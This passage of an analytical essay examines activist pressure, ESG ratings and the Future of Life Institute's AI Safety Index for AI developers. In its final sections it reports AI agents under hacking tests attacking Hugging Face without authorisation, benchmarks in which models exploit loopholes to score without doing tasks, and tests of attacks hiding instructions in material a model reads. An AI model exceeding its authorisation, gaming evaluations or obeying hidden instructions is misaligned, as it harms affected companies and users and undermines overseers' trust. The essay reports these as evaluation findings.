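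Dividing emissions by revenue is another possible weakness. If a company's revenue grows by 10% and its emissions don't change, its carbon intensity falls by 9%, about as much as the effect in the table. Matching companies within industries controls for industry-wide changes, such as a rise in the price of oil, but not for one company's sales growth.

The reductions occurred mainly in companies with many shareholders subject to stewardship codes, national rules that encourage big investors to monitor the companies they own. Companies with few such shareholders showed a much smaller reduction, which could have been due to chance. This suggests that investors acted on the activists' information, whereas in Feddersen and Gilligan's model the pressure comes from buyers. Share prices fell by 0.34% on average in the three days around an accusation, and by about 0.6 percentage points more if the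 accusation concerned an environmental issue that mattered to the company's finances.

Brendel and colleagues didn't check whether the accusations were true. They argue that most were probably true, because they found only one case in which a company had sued a group for defamation or a group had turned out to be wrong. I don't think this proves much, since a falsely accused company might not sue if a lawsuit would keep the accusation in the news. The sources of the accusations would be more informative, but they were given in the campaign summaries in only 41 cases. The source was leaked company documents in 56% of those cases and laboratory tests in 12%.

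Campaigns may also affect the people who run a company. *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) examines more than 30,000 campaigns against American companies. According to Brendel and colleagues, the paper links activism to forced departures of chief executives and to changes in executive pay. But a scandal can lead to both a campaign and a chief executive's dismissal without either causing the other.

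### Before the shareholders vote

Campaign timing offers another way to separate cause from coincidence. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) studies 2,512 campaigns by 731 groups against 523 American companies between 2010 and 2021. The version revised in January 2026 examines when each campaign took place relative to the company's annual meeting, where shareholders vote on proposals about the environment and other matters.

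Activist campaigns are five to six times more likely in the week of a company's annual meeting than in other weeks. But most shareholders vote in advance, so a protest outside the hall comes too late to change the result. At Microsoft's 2023 meeting, for example, more than 85% of the shares entitled to vote had been voted early.

Meeting-day campaigns bring attention. When new groups campaigned, the company got more bad press and the group got more donations. When experienced groups campaigned, shareholders were about two percentage points more likely to file a proposal on the same issue the following year. Neither kind of campaign measurably improved the company's environmental and social scores.

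Shareholder proposals were about 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if an activist group had campaigned on the same issue two or six months before the meeting than if the group had campaigned more than six months before. A proposal counted as a success if it won the vote or if the shareholders behind it withdrew it because of a promise from the company. Normally, about a third of such proposals succeed. After experienced groups campaigned three to six months before a meeting, companies' environmental and social scores rose by about 2% over the next year.

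Fioretti and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of reputation. An unknown group can't sway a vote, so it might as well seek publicity. Once people take it seriously, it can campaign earlier, giving up some publicity for influence. Campaigning early therefore signals credibility, because a group with no influence would get nothing for the publicity it gave up. This resembles Heijnen's expensive advertisement, except that the group gives up publicity instead of money.

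The study found no meaningful change in companies' sales after a campaign. Total sales are a blunt measure, so this is weak evidence against the theory that activists work by informing buyers. If a food company has 50 brands of equal size and a campaign drives away a tenth of one brand's customers, the company's sales fall by 0.2%, which is too little to detect in quarterly accounts. A company that gives in before a boycott begins won't lose any sales either, even if it gave in because it feared losing them.

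Activists choose when to campaign as well as which companies to target. A group might start a campaign because it has heard that the company is ready to negotiate, and the campaign would then get credit for a deal that was coming anyway. Van der Made's model predicts that activists start with the companies that can change most cheaply. Fioretti and colleagues found little sign that groups moved on to different kinds of companies as they gained experience, but they could compare companies only on traits like size, press coverage and ownership, and couldn't observe what a change would cost each one.

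They therefore looked for campaigns whose dates had nothing to do with the targets. The campaign group Fashion Revolution publishes the Fashion Transparency Index, a scorecard of clothing brands. From 2016 to 2019 it released the index on 23 or 24 April to mark the anniversary of the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh. Only some brands happened to hold their annual meetings soon afterwards.

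Among 97 listed companies, shareholder proposals on the index's issues were 7 percentage points more likely to succeed if the index came out before the meeting. Companies whose meetings took place two months after publication raised their index scores by roughly 10 points over the next year. But the index grades brands on what they disclose, so a brand could gain points by publishing a list of its suppliers even if conditions at those suppliers stayed the same.

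### Advertisers who left and readers who stayed

Activists sometimes have two audiences, and only one may respond. In 2020 the Brazilian branch of Sleeping Giants, an online movement against misinformation, campaigned against three news sites that it accused of publishing falsehoods. It asked each company whose advertisements appeared on the sites, via Twitter, to stop advertising there.

*Analyzing the "Sleeping Giants" Activism Model in Brazil* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) counted 192 requests from activists to companies. In 161 cases, or 84%, the company gave an answer the activists accepted. Of the companies that replied, nearly half did so within a day and about 90% within a week. Many of the companies may not have known where their advertisements were, because services such as Google Ads place them automatically. An advertiser can block a site by adding it to a list.

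We would expect this from the threshold in the tuna example. An advertiser loses almost nothing by blocking one small website, so even a slight risk of embarrassment is enough to make it do so. The company could also easily verify the activists' claim by opening the page and seeing its own advertisement.

The requests seem to have embarrassed companies only slightly. Tweets that mentioned a company became more hostile in the hours after a request, but they returned to normal within weeks even if the company never replied. Companies that refused faced about as much pressure as those that agreed. Companies under heavier pressure answered faster, but they were no more likely to answer.

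The study detected no response from readers of the sites the activists targeted. Ribeiro and colleagues used similar, untargeted sites to estimate how much attention each target would otherwise have received over the next 25 weeks. They needed this comparison because the pandemic was sending more people to news sites of all kinds.

| Targeted site | Reactions to its tweets, compared with the estimate | Google searches for it, compared with the estimate |
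|---|---|---|
| Jornal da Cidade | +29% | −1% |
| Brasil Sem Medo | −36% | −13% |
| Conexão Política | −32% | +36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but several were large. The study covered only three sites, so it could not have confirmed an effect even if the campaigns had reduced one site's audience by a third. Its results therefore show no detectable change, which does not rule out a real one.

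The result for advertisers also has weaknesses. The study counted what companies said they would do, and in three cases the activists later found a company's advertisements back on the site. The study had no comparison group of advertisers whom nobody had asked, and it did not measure the sites' income, which the activists were trying to reduce.

Readers may have ignored the campaign because they liked the sites or distrusted the activists. They also had less reason to listen than buyers of dolphin-safe tuna do, because they had already read the articles and formed their own opinions.

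### Whether a grade describes conduct

In most of these cases the activist reported something specific, such as a wage or the location of an advertisement. A rating condenses hundreds of facts into one grade, and buyers can't easily tell whether the grade describes what the company does.

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested KLD's environmental ratings against pollution records and violations of environmental rules. KLD gave each company a list of "concerns" for bad conduct and a list of "strengths" for good conduct. The concerns summarized a company's past environmental record fairly well. Companies with more concerns also went on to pollute slightly more and break slightly more rules. The strengths didn't accurately predict pollution or violations. KLD could have made better predictions from data that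 were already public.

KLD's strength ratings therefore did not help investors find cleaner companies. In Volle and González's model, an activist should praise good companies rather than expose bad ones when good ones are rare, but this assumes the activist can recognise a good company. KLD was better at recognising bad ones, because fines and spills leave a record, while good conduct is often just the absence of such events.

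KLD's strength ratings may still have measured something that a company's own emissions don't show, such as whether it sells products that help its customers pollute less. And if poor ratings push companies to clean up, as Chatterji and Toffel found a year later, those ratings will look like bad predictors because companies responded to them.

Official records are also an imperfect measure of corporate conduct. American factories report their own toxic emissions, and regulators find violations only where they inspect. If regulators inspect companies with bad reputations more often, those companies will have more violations on record even if their conduct is no worse than other companies'.

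### Six raters and two companies

If ratings measured conduct well, different raters would give the same company similar grades. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six leading ESG rating agencies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

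If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 will agree on which of two randomly chosen companies is better about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two agencies that agreed most would rank only about 75% of such pairs the same way.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon traced the disagreement to three sources, which an invented example can help distinguish. One rater scores tuna companies A and B out of 10 for sparing dolphins and for treatment of crews, which it measures by how many sailors quit, and then averages the two scores. A gets 9 for dolphins and 3 for crews, an average of 6, while B gets 4 and 7, an average of 5.5. The table shows how a second rater could reverse this ranking by changing one thing.

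| What the second rater does differently | Source of disagreement | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Also scores lobbying, giving A 2 and B 8 | Scope | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Judges crew treatment by lawsuits over unpaid wages, giving A 1 and B 8 | Measurement | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Counts crews twice as heavily as dolphins | Weights | 5.0 | 6.0 |

In the real ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

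People can reasonably disagree about whether lobbying belongs in a rating or whether crews matter more than dolphins, and a buyer could pick the rater who shares her values. That doesn't help when raters disagree over measurement, because both claim to be reporting how the same company treats its crew. Even a buyer who cares only about crews wouldn't know which company to choose.

Part of the trouble is that raters seem to form an overall impression of a company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others too, which they call the rater effect. It could be a halo effect like the one Etilé and Teyssier suspected in the buyers they studied. It could also arise if an agency assigns one analyst to each company and some analysts are stricter than others.

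The split between the three sources of disagreement depends on how the researchers sorted the raters' hundreds of indicators into categories. In the example, sailors who quit and lawsuits over wages both went into "crew treatment", so the difference counted as measurement. If "staff turnover" and "legal disputes" had been separate categories, the same difference would have counted as scope. Finer categories would probably have reduced measurement's share, but they wouldn't have brought the ratings closer together.

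Agreement among raters would not prove accuracy either. Six agencies that all copied their figures from company reports would agree even if those reports were wrong. Ratings can also change after people have used them. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that one large provider had rewritten many of its past ESG scores. An economist who downloads old scores today may therefore be testing scores that no investor saw at the time.

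Disagreement among raters also weakens the incentive to improve, much as errors in a test do. If only half the raters notice what a tuna company spends on its crews, the company's manager may study what each rater counts and work on that instead.

### Better scores and the same pollution

Suppose tuna company A owns ten boats, and one of them accounts for most of the dolphins its fleet kills. A sells that boat to company C, which nobody rates. A's record and score improve, but the boat fishes as before and kills just as many dolphins.

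Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that American companies under environmental pressure sold polluting factories to companies under less pressure, often ones that already had supply contracts or joint ventures with the seller. Pollution didn't fall after the sales, but the sellers got better ESG ratings, spent less on compliance, and talked more about their green policies on calls with investors.

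Each of these sales might even leave the activist worse off, because the plant now belongs to a company with less to fear from exposure. A measure based only on the conduct of the activist's targets would still count the sale as a success.

Brendel and colleagues checked whether sales like these could explain their result. They left out companies whose total assets had shrunk, and the fall in emissions remained. They also found no significant rise in emissions among the accused companies' suppliers. Both checks make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because a company could sell a dirty plant and buy a clean one of the same value without shrinking, and the buyer of the dirty plant might not be a supplier.

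The surest way to check whether production has improved is to track individual plants instead of companies. If a boat's record is public, an activist can see whether it kills fewer dolphins, whichever company it works for. Harrison and Scorse could do something close to this because they had data on individual factories. Most ratings cover whole companies, and a company can change which operations belong to it far more cheaply than it can change how they produce.

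## Safety scorecards of AI developers and the evidence behind them

Someone who uses a chatbot every day can't tell how carefully its developer looked for dangers before releasing it. A model that could help a terrorist make a weapon may still write good emails for other users. A developer's safety work is therefore largely a credence attribute, and several outside groups publish grades for it. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It has graded AI developers four times since December 2024.

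### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test part of this work on the released model by asking it for help with something dangerous or trying to trick it into breaking its rules, and counting how often they succeed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, on which the startup Gray Swan compares leading models. In one, an attacker hides instructions in material the AI has to read. Within 15 attempts, the attacks worked on Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

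A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tries can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Most outsiders also lack access to versions of the models without the usual refusals, which the leading developers test to find out what a model could do if someone got past those refusals.

Other parts of the work never leave the company:

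| Safety practice | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | A lot, by testing the released model |
| Resisting hidden instructions | A lot, by testing the released model |
| Having a written safety plan | The text, if the developer publishes it |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | The results that the developer chooses to report |
| Following the safety plan | Very little, unless an employee or a journalist reveals it |
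| Protecting the model from thieves | Very little |
| Controlling how staff use a model before its release | Very little |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests relate to use inside the company, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

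Even outside testing before release may not be independent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, and the auditors in Gujarat wrote false reports when the factories they audited chose and paid them.

Outside assessors may soon get more access to AI developers. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which an outside party should assess each company's safety practices. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would embed evaluators with "employee-like access". By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Under the accord, though, the assessors report to a committee of the company's own board. Their reports might improve a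 company's conduct, but buyers will learn nothing from them unless someone publishes the findings.

### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute first chooses the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, it used Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, to find the developers with the most capable models, and checked that they were still investing in new ones. It also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top at the time, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

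The institute then collects facts about each company under 37 headings, which it calls indicators. They fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities, and how far outsiders take part.
- Current Harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, known incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the company's published plan for finding and handling severe risks.
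- Existential Safety (4) covers strategy and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers what the company publishes, which voluntary commitments it has signed, and how it deals with lawmakers.

Most of the evidence comes from public documents, such as research papers, policies and the reports that developers publish with new models. News reports provide evidence of some practices that companies haven't disclosed. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey in April 2026. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policies and only three were about the use of models inside the company. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

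The institute chooses seven experts to read the evidence. Most are university researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know. The institute sets no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer might give most weight to a company's published strategy and another to its research.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus changes the number by about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' numbers in each domain and then averages the six domain scores. If four reviewers give a company a B, a B-, a C+ and a C in one domain, the numbers are 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, so the domain score is 2.5.

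The institute appears to round down when it turns a score back into a letter, since this rule reproduces the overall grades in all four scorecards. The 2.5 becomes a C+ because it is below 2.7, the value of a B-. Anthropic's 2.66 is also a C+, even though it is much closer to a B-.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers gave equal weight to each indicator within a domain, one in Governance & Accountability would count two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing.

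### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
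| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

This edition was still current in early December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute listed it among the recent projects on its home page.

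The widest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta, so the division between the top three and the rest is fairly secure. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful, because one reviewer could have reversed it by changing one grade.

Letter grades can make small changes look bigger. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28, and its grade dropped from a C+ to a C. If four reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have caused this by each lowering one grade a single step. The institute's text lists the 2.28 as a C+ in one place, but its scorecard lists it as a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

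### Why the editions are hard to compare

The next table compares this edition with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The first two editions list Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
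| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic's score | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
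| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the six companies graded in the first edition rose from 1.25 to 1.63 in the latest. The overall average is now only 1.27 because the three companies that joined later all score below 0.9.

Some of that rise comes from changes in what the institute measured. Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.51 between the first two editions. Its transparency grade went from a D+ to an A-, which added between 0.33 and 0.45 to the overall score. But the institute had also changed what the transparency domain covered. In 2024 it covered lobbying, testimony to lawmakers, company leaders' statements about catastrophic risks, and a transparency score from Stanford. In 2025 the institute moved lobbying to another domain and added indicators including whether companies publish the standing instructions they give their models.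 Anthropic may well have become more open in those seven months, but the score of a company that changed nothing could also have risen or fallen a lot.

Other indicators in the first edition covered carbon offsets and military uses of AI. Later editions dropped carbon offsets. Both 2025 editions also left out military uses, which the Summer 2026 edition brought back.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because they share 35 indicators and six reviewers. Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the second, and the average score fell by 0.16. The reviewers say that companies moved backwards, for instance by weakening their promises to pause development if risks grew too high. But two reviewers also left the panel and one joined, which could have had a similar effect. If the two who left had graded half a point higher than everyone else, their departure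 would have lowered scores by about 0.13.

A company's location also affects its grades. The Summer 2025 edition warned that it judged companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The institute now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules with each domain, but some indicators still fit Chinese companies badly. One is whether a company has reported its safety practices to the G7, which China doesn't belong to.

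### What silence costs a company

In the first edition, a company that didn't engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain, which lowered its overall score by about 0.05. OpenAI declined to take part, but it would have received the same D+ without the penalty.

The institute has since made engagement with the survey an ordinary indicator, now one of ten in Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally and gave an A+ for answering the survey and an F for not answering, answering would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07.

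A company that stays silent can lose more than this, because its answers also serve as evidence in other domains. Meta answered for the first time in 2026, while xAI, which had always answered before, did not. Their earlier scores were similar, so their grades allow a rough comparison between answering and staying silent.

| | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 |
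|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | F | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing | C | D | D- | D+ |
| Overall score | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

xAI's scores fell most in Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, and Meta's rose most in Information Sharing. The survey is relevant to both domains, so this is what we would expect if answering it raises scores. But Meta also published a more detailed safety framework over the same period. DeepSeek has never answered the survey, yet its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, so scores can swing as much as xAI's did without any change in whether a company answers.

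Answering the surveys doesn't guarantee a good grade either. Z.ai has answered every one and scores almost exactly the same as Alibaba Cloud, which has answered none.

Reviewers also disagree about how to interpret a company's silence. In 2026, some reviewers found little to evaluate at companies that publish almost nothing about whistleblowing, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation. If a company could easily prove its good conduct, silence would suggest that it had something to hide. But a survey answer isn't proof, and a company might stay silent because it has no staff for surveys or doesn't care what the institute thinks.

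### Whether the grades measure paperwork

The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. It can't verify what companies claim, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. For example, it reports that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice, citing the company's own survey answer.

Some of its advice also concerns documents. In the Summer 2025 edition, the institute listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort" and told four of the seven to publish their full whistleblowing policies. In the next edition, it credited Google DeepMind with better accountability because the company had shared details of its policy, though employees may have had the same protection before.

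One test of how much openness matters is to leave out the Information Sharing domain. Companies' scores would then fall by at most about 0.2, though this is only an estimate because the institute publishes domain results as letters. The order would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be too close to rank. Anthropic's first place therefore doesn't depend on that domain, although publishing more could still help it in others.

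The other domains also rely on company documents, except Current Harms, which the institute grades mainly on test results and known incidents. The same three companies lead in that domain, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C- and Meta gets a D-. Meta ranks above both overall because it does better in the domains that depend on what a company discloses. Neither Chinese company has published a safety framework.

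Meta may be better at writing documents than at making safe products. But reviewers also marked it down for harm to children, citing a $375 million jury verdict against it. American courts and newspapers may uncover more such evidence than Chinese ones, which would make the Chinese companies look better than they are.

A company can get a higher grade for its safety framework while weakening the commitments in it. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous to handle. It replaced this with a commitment only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and one reviewer thought this had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B-, because reviewers found the new framework more detailed than any other company's. Meta's grade also rose, although it too had weakened its commitment to pause.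 A reader could easily mistake the higher grades for evidence that these companies had become more likely to pause in an emergency.

The reviewers lower a company's grade when somebody reveals bad conduct. They found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. As with KLD's environmental ratings, bad conduct that reaches the courts or the press is easier to grade than good conduct inside the company.

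The institute also considers its assessment of current harm incomplete, because benchmarks don't capture problems such as self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot. It therefore advises readers to treat good results as a minimum. It may also undervalue a company's safety culture because it focuses on documented practices.

### Other scorecards

Three other projects grade some of the same companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an index that began in 2023 at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Its researchers choose indicators and companies, gather and score information, and then work with the companies to clarify and improve what they disclose. The nonprofit SaferAI rates how well developers' published frameworks manage risk. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what developers do to prevent catastrophes.

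| Scorecard | Who runs it | What it grades | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | A nonprofit that also campaigns on AI | Safety practices in six domains | July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers | How much developers disclose | December 2025 |
| SaferAI's ratings | A research nonprofit | Published safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | One person | Work to prevent catastrophes | September 2025 |

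The transparency index grades disclosure rather than conduct, so a developer could in principle do well on it by honestly describing careless practices. This makes it a poor guide to how safe a company is, but readers can see from its name what it measures, whereas readers of the AI Safety Index have to work out how much of each grade reflects openness.

AI Lab Watch had gone about ten months without an update when the Summer 2026 grades came out. An unmaintained scorecard puts no pressure on a company to improve, and readers may not notice that its grades describe models that have since been replaced.

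Agreement among these scorecards would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI Safety Index draws on the other three. Its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI collected, though the institute's reviewers do their own grading. If SaferAI missed an important flaw in a company's framework, those reviewers might well miss it too. The index also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, which the institute extends to newer work and more companies, and the index's first edition counted the Stanford transparency score as an indicator.

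Gray Swan's tests provide a more independent comparison, since they measure what models do. One test measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, which fits the institute's ranking. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, even though the institute ranks Google DeepMind third and xAI seventh. Google's models did best in another test, which measured resistance to hidden instructions.

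These results show how much a company's rank can depend on what the grader chooses to test. They don't show that the institute ranked Google DeepMind wrongly, because the two results come from different Google models, all of which may be newer than the ones the institute's reviewers considered.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It has developed benchmarks with Nvidia, which might make it reluctant to embarrass the company. But it reported that an Nvidia model was the easiest to manipulate with hidden instructions, which is a good reason to take its results seriously.

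### What the graders want

The Future of Life Institute wants to change laws and company conduct as well as inform buyers. When the Summer 2025 grades came out, its president, Max Tegmark, said they showed that self-regulation wasn't working and that only legally binding safety standards would solve the problem. The 2026 edition calls for outside verification and for companies to keep their promises to pause, whatever their competitors do. The institute also grades companies on their dealings with lawmakers and on whether they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

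An organisation that wants new laws has a reason to grade harshly, because high grades across the industry would make the laws seem unnecessary. An activist who wants buyers to think badly of every tuna company has the same incentive. No developer has scored above a C+, which could reflect a fair judgement or a grader with very high standards. The ranking is easier to trust than the grades themselves, since the case for regulation doesn't depend on whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first.

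The ranking could still favour companies that share the graders' views, but the evidence for this is weak. Anthropic got credit for its generally positive attitude to safety laws, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. But Z.ai, the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence, got a D in the domain that counts endorsements. Reviewers also sharply criticised Anthropic over its military work and its retreat from the promise to pause.

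The institute says it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential so that they can be candid. If it published the grades without names, readers could see how much the reviewers disagree and whether one or two of them decide the ranking. It could also calculate the change in each company's score using only the reviewers who graded both editions, which would show whether a score fell because the company did worse or because the panel changed.

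## What followed after AI developers were graded

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised four AI developers to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had already done. A year later, Anthropic was the only other company that had done so, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). At most one of the four had therefore followed the advice, which would have required little of them.

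It is hard to tell whether the grades persuaded Anthropic, and the same is true of most of what developers have done since the grading began. The table lists the main changes from 2026 and the reasons companies or observers have given for them.

| Change | Companies | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the institute's survey for the first time | Meta | The index itself |
| Stopped answering the survey | xAI | None known |
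| Published or expanded a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Legal deadlines in the US and the EU |
| Weakened a promise to pause | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Competitors, in some cases |
| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic, OpenAI | An attack by OpenAI's agents in July, and the White House accord |

### What the grades can explain

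Meta's survey answers are the only change in the table that must be a response to the index. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them now answer it. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, but their share fell from 63% to 56% because the index added a company. Tegmark may well know what the companies discuss, but he also runs the index, and a company can answer the survey without becoming safer.

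No company appears to have said publicly that it changed its safety work because of a grade. This is only weak evidence that the grades don't matter, because a company that admitted giving in to pressure would invite more of it.

The institute itself links the fuller safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines, and the pattern across companies partly supports this. All five companies with a framework are American or American-owned. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no framework in June 2026 despite poor grades in earlier editions, so bad grades weren't enough to produce one. An approaching deadline isn't always enough either, since Mistral, which is based in the EU, also had no framework.

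Grades are more likely to lead developers to write documents than to make expensive changes. Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year and would lose one customer in a thousand, or $20 million in sales, if it received a poor grade. It would spend $100,000 on a policy document to avoid that grade, but it wouldn't delay a new model for a month if the delay cost $500 million. Similarly, the companies that MSCI downgraded adjusted only their governance.

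### Promises that depend on competitors

A promise to pause is one of the most expensive for a developer to keep. The institute's reviewers found that four companies had weakened their promises by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to change its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework.

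The reviewers worry that these conditions encourage a race to the bottom. Suppose each of four developers would pause if the other three did, but would continue if even one rival continued. There are then two equilibria, one where all four pause and one where none do. If each developer expects the others to continue, all four will continue, even though they would all have preferred to pause together.

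Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, all of these calls require several companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. None of the proposals defines what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it had started. Someone would also have to check that the other companies had stopped, and reading policy documents would not be enough to do that.

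The index publicised this retreat but didn't prevent it. Axios put the weakened pledges in its headline and mentioned the ranking further down. A customer who read the story would have learned about the weaker pledges, which the companies had little reason to advertise.

### Who reads the grades

Journalists are the best-documented audience. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature* among the publications that covered its December 2025 edition.

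Business customers are also hearing about the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises companies that buy AI services to treat the index as a guide to how well a supplier is run rather than a ranking of products. It recommends asking suppliers for their latest test results and for an explanation whenever they change a safety commitment. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that any buyer has followed it. It is also unclear whether investors and employees act on the grades.

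Reviewers for the latest edition of the index received summaries of relevant state laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as background for their grades. So if a state passes a law and the companies' grades later change, the law may have affected both what the companies did and how the reviewers judged it.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run themselves. These customers can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. The objection is reasonable for indicators based on the assumption that the developer controls how people use its model. But Mistral also hasn't published a safety framework, which it could do while still releasing open-weight models.

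### What graders could have known in June

From July 11 to 13, 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities, and nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. The attack came about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and it provides a rough check on what the index could detect.

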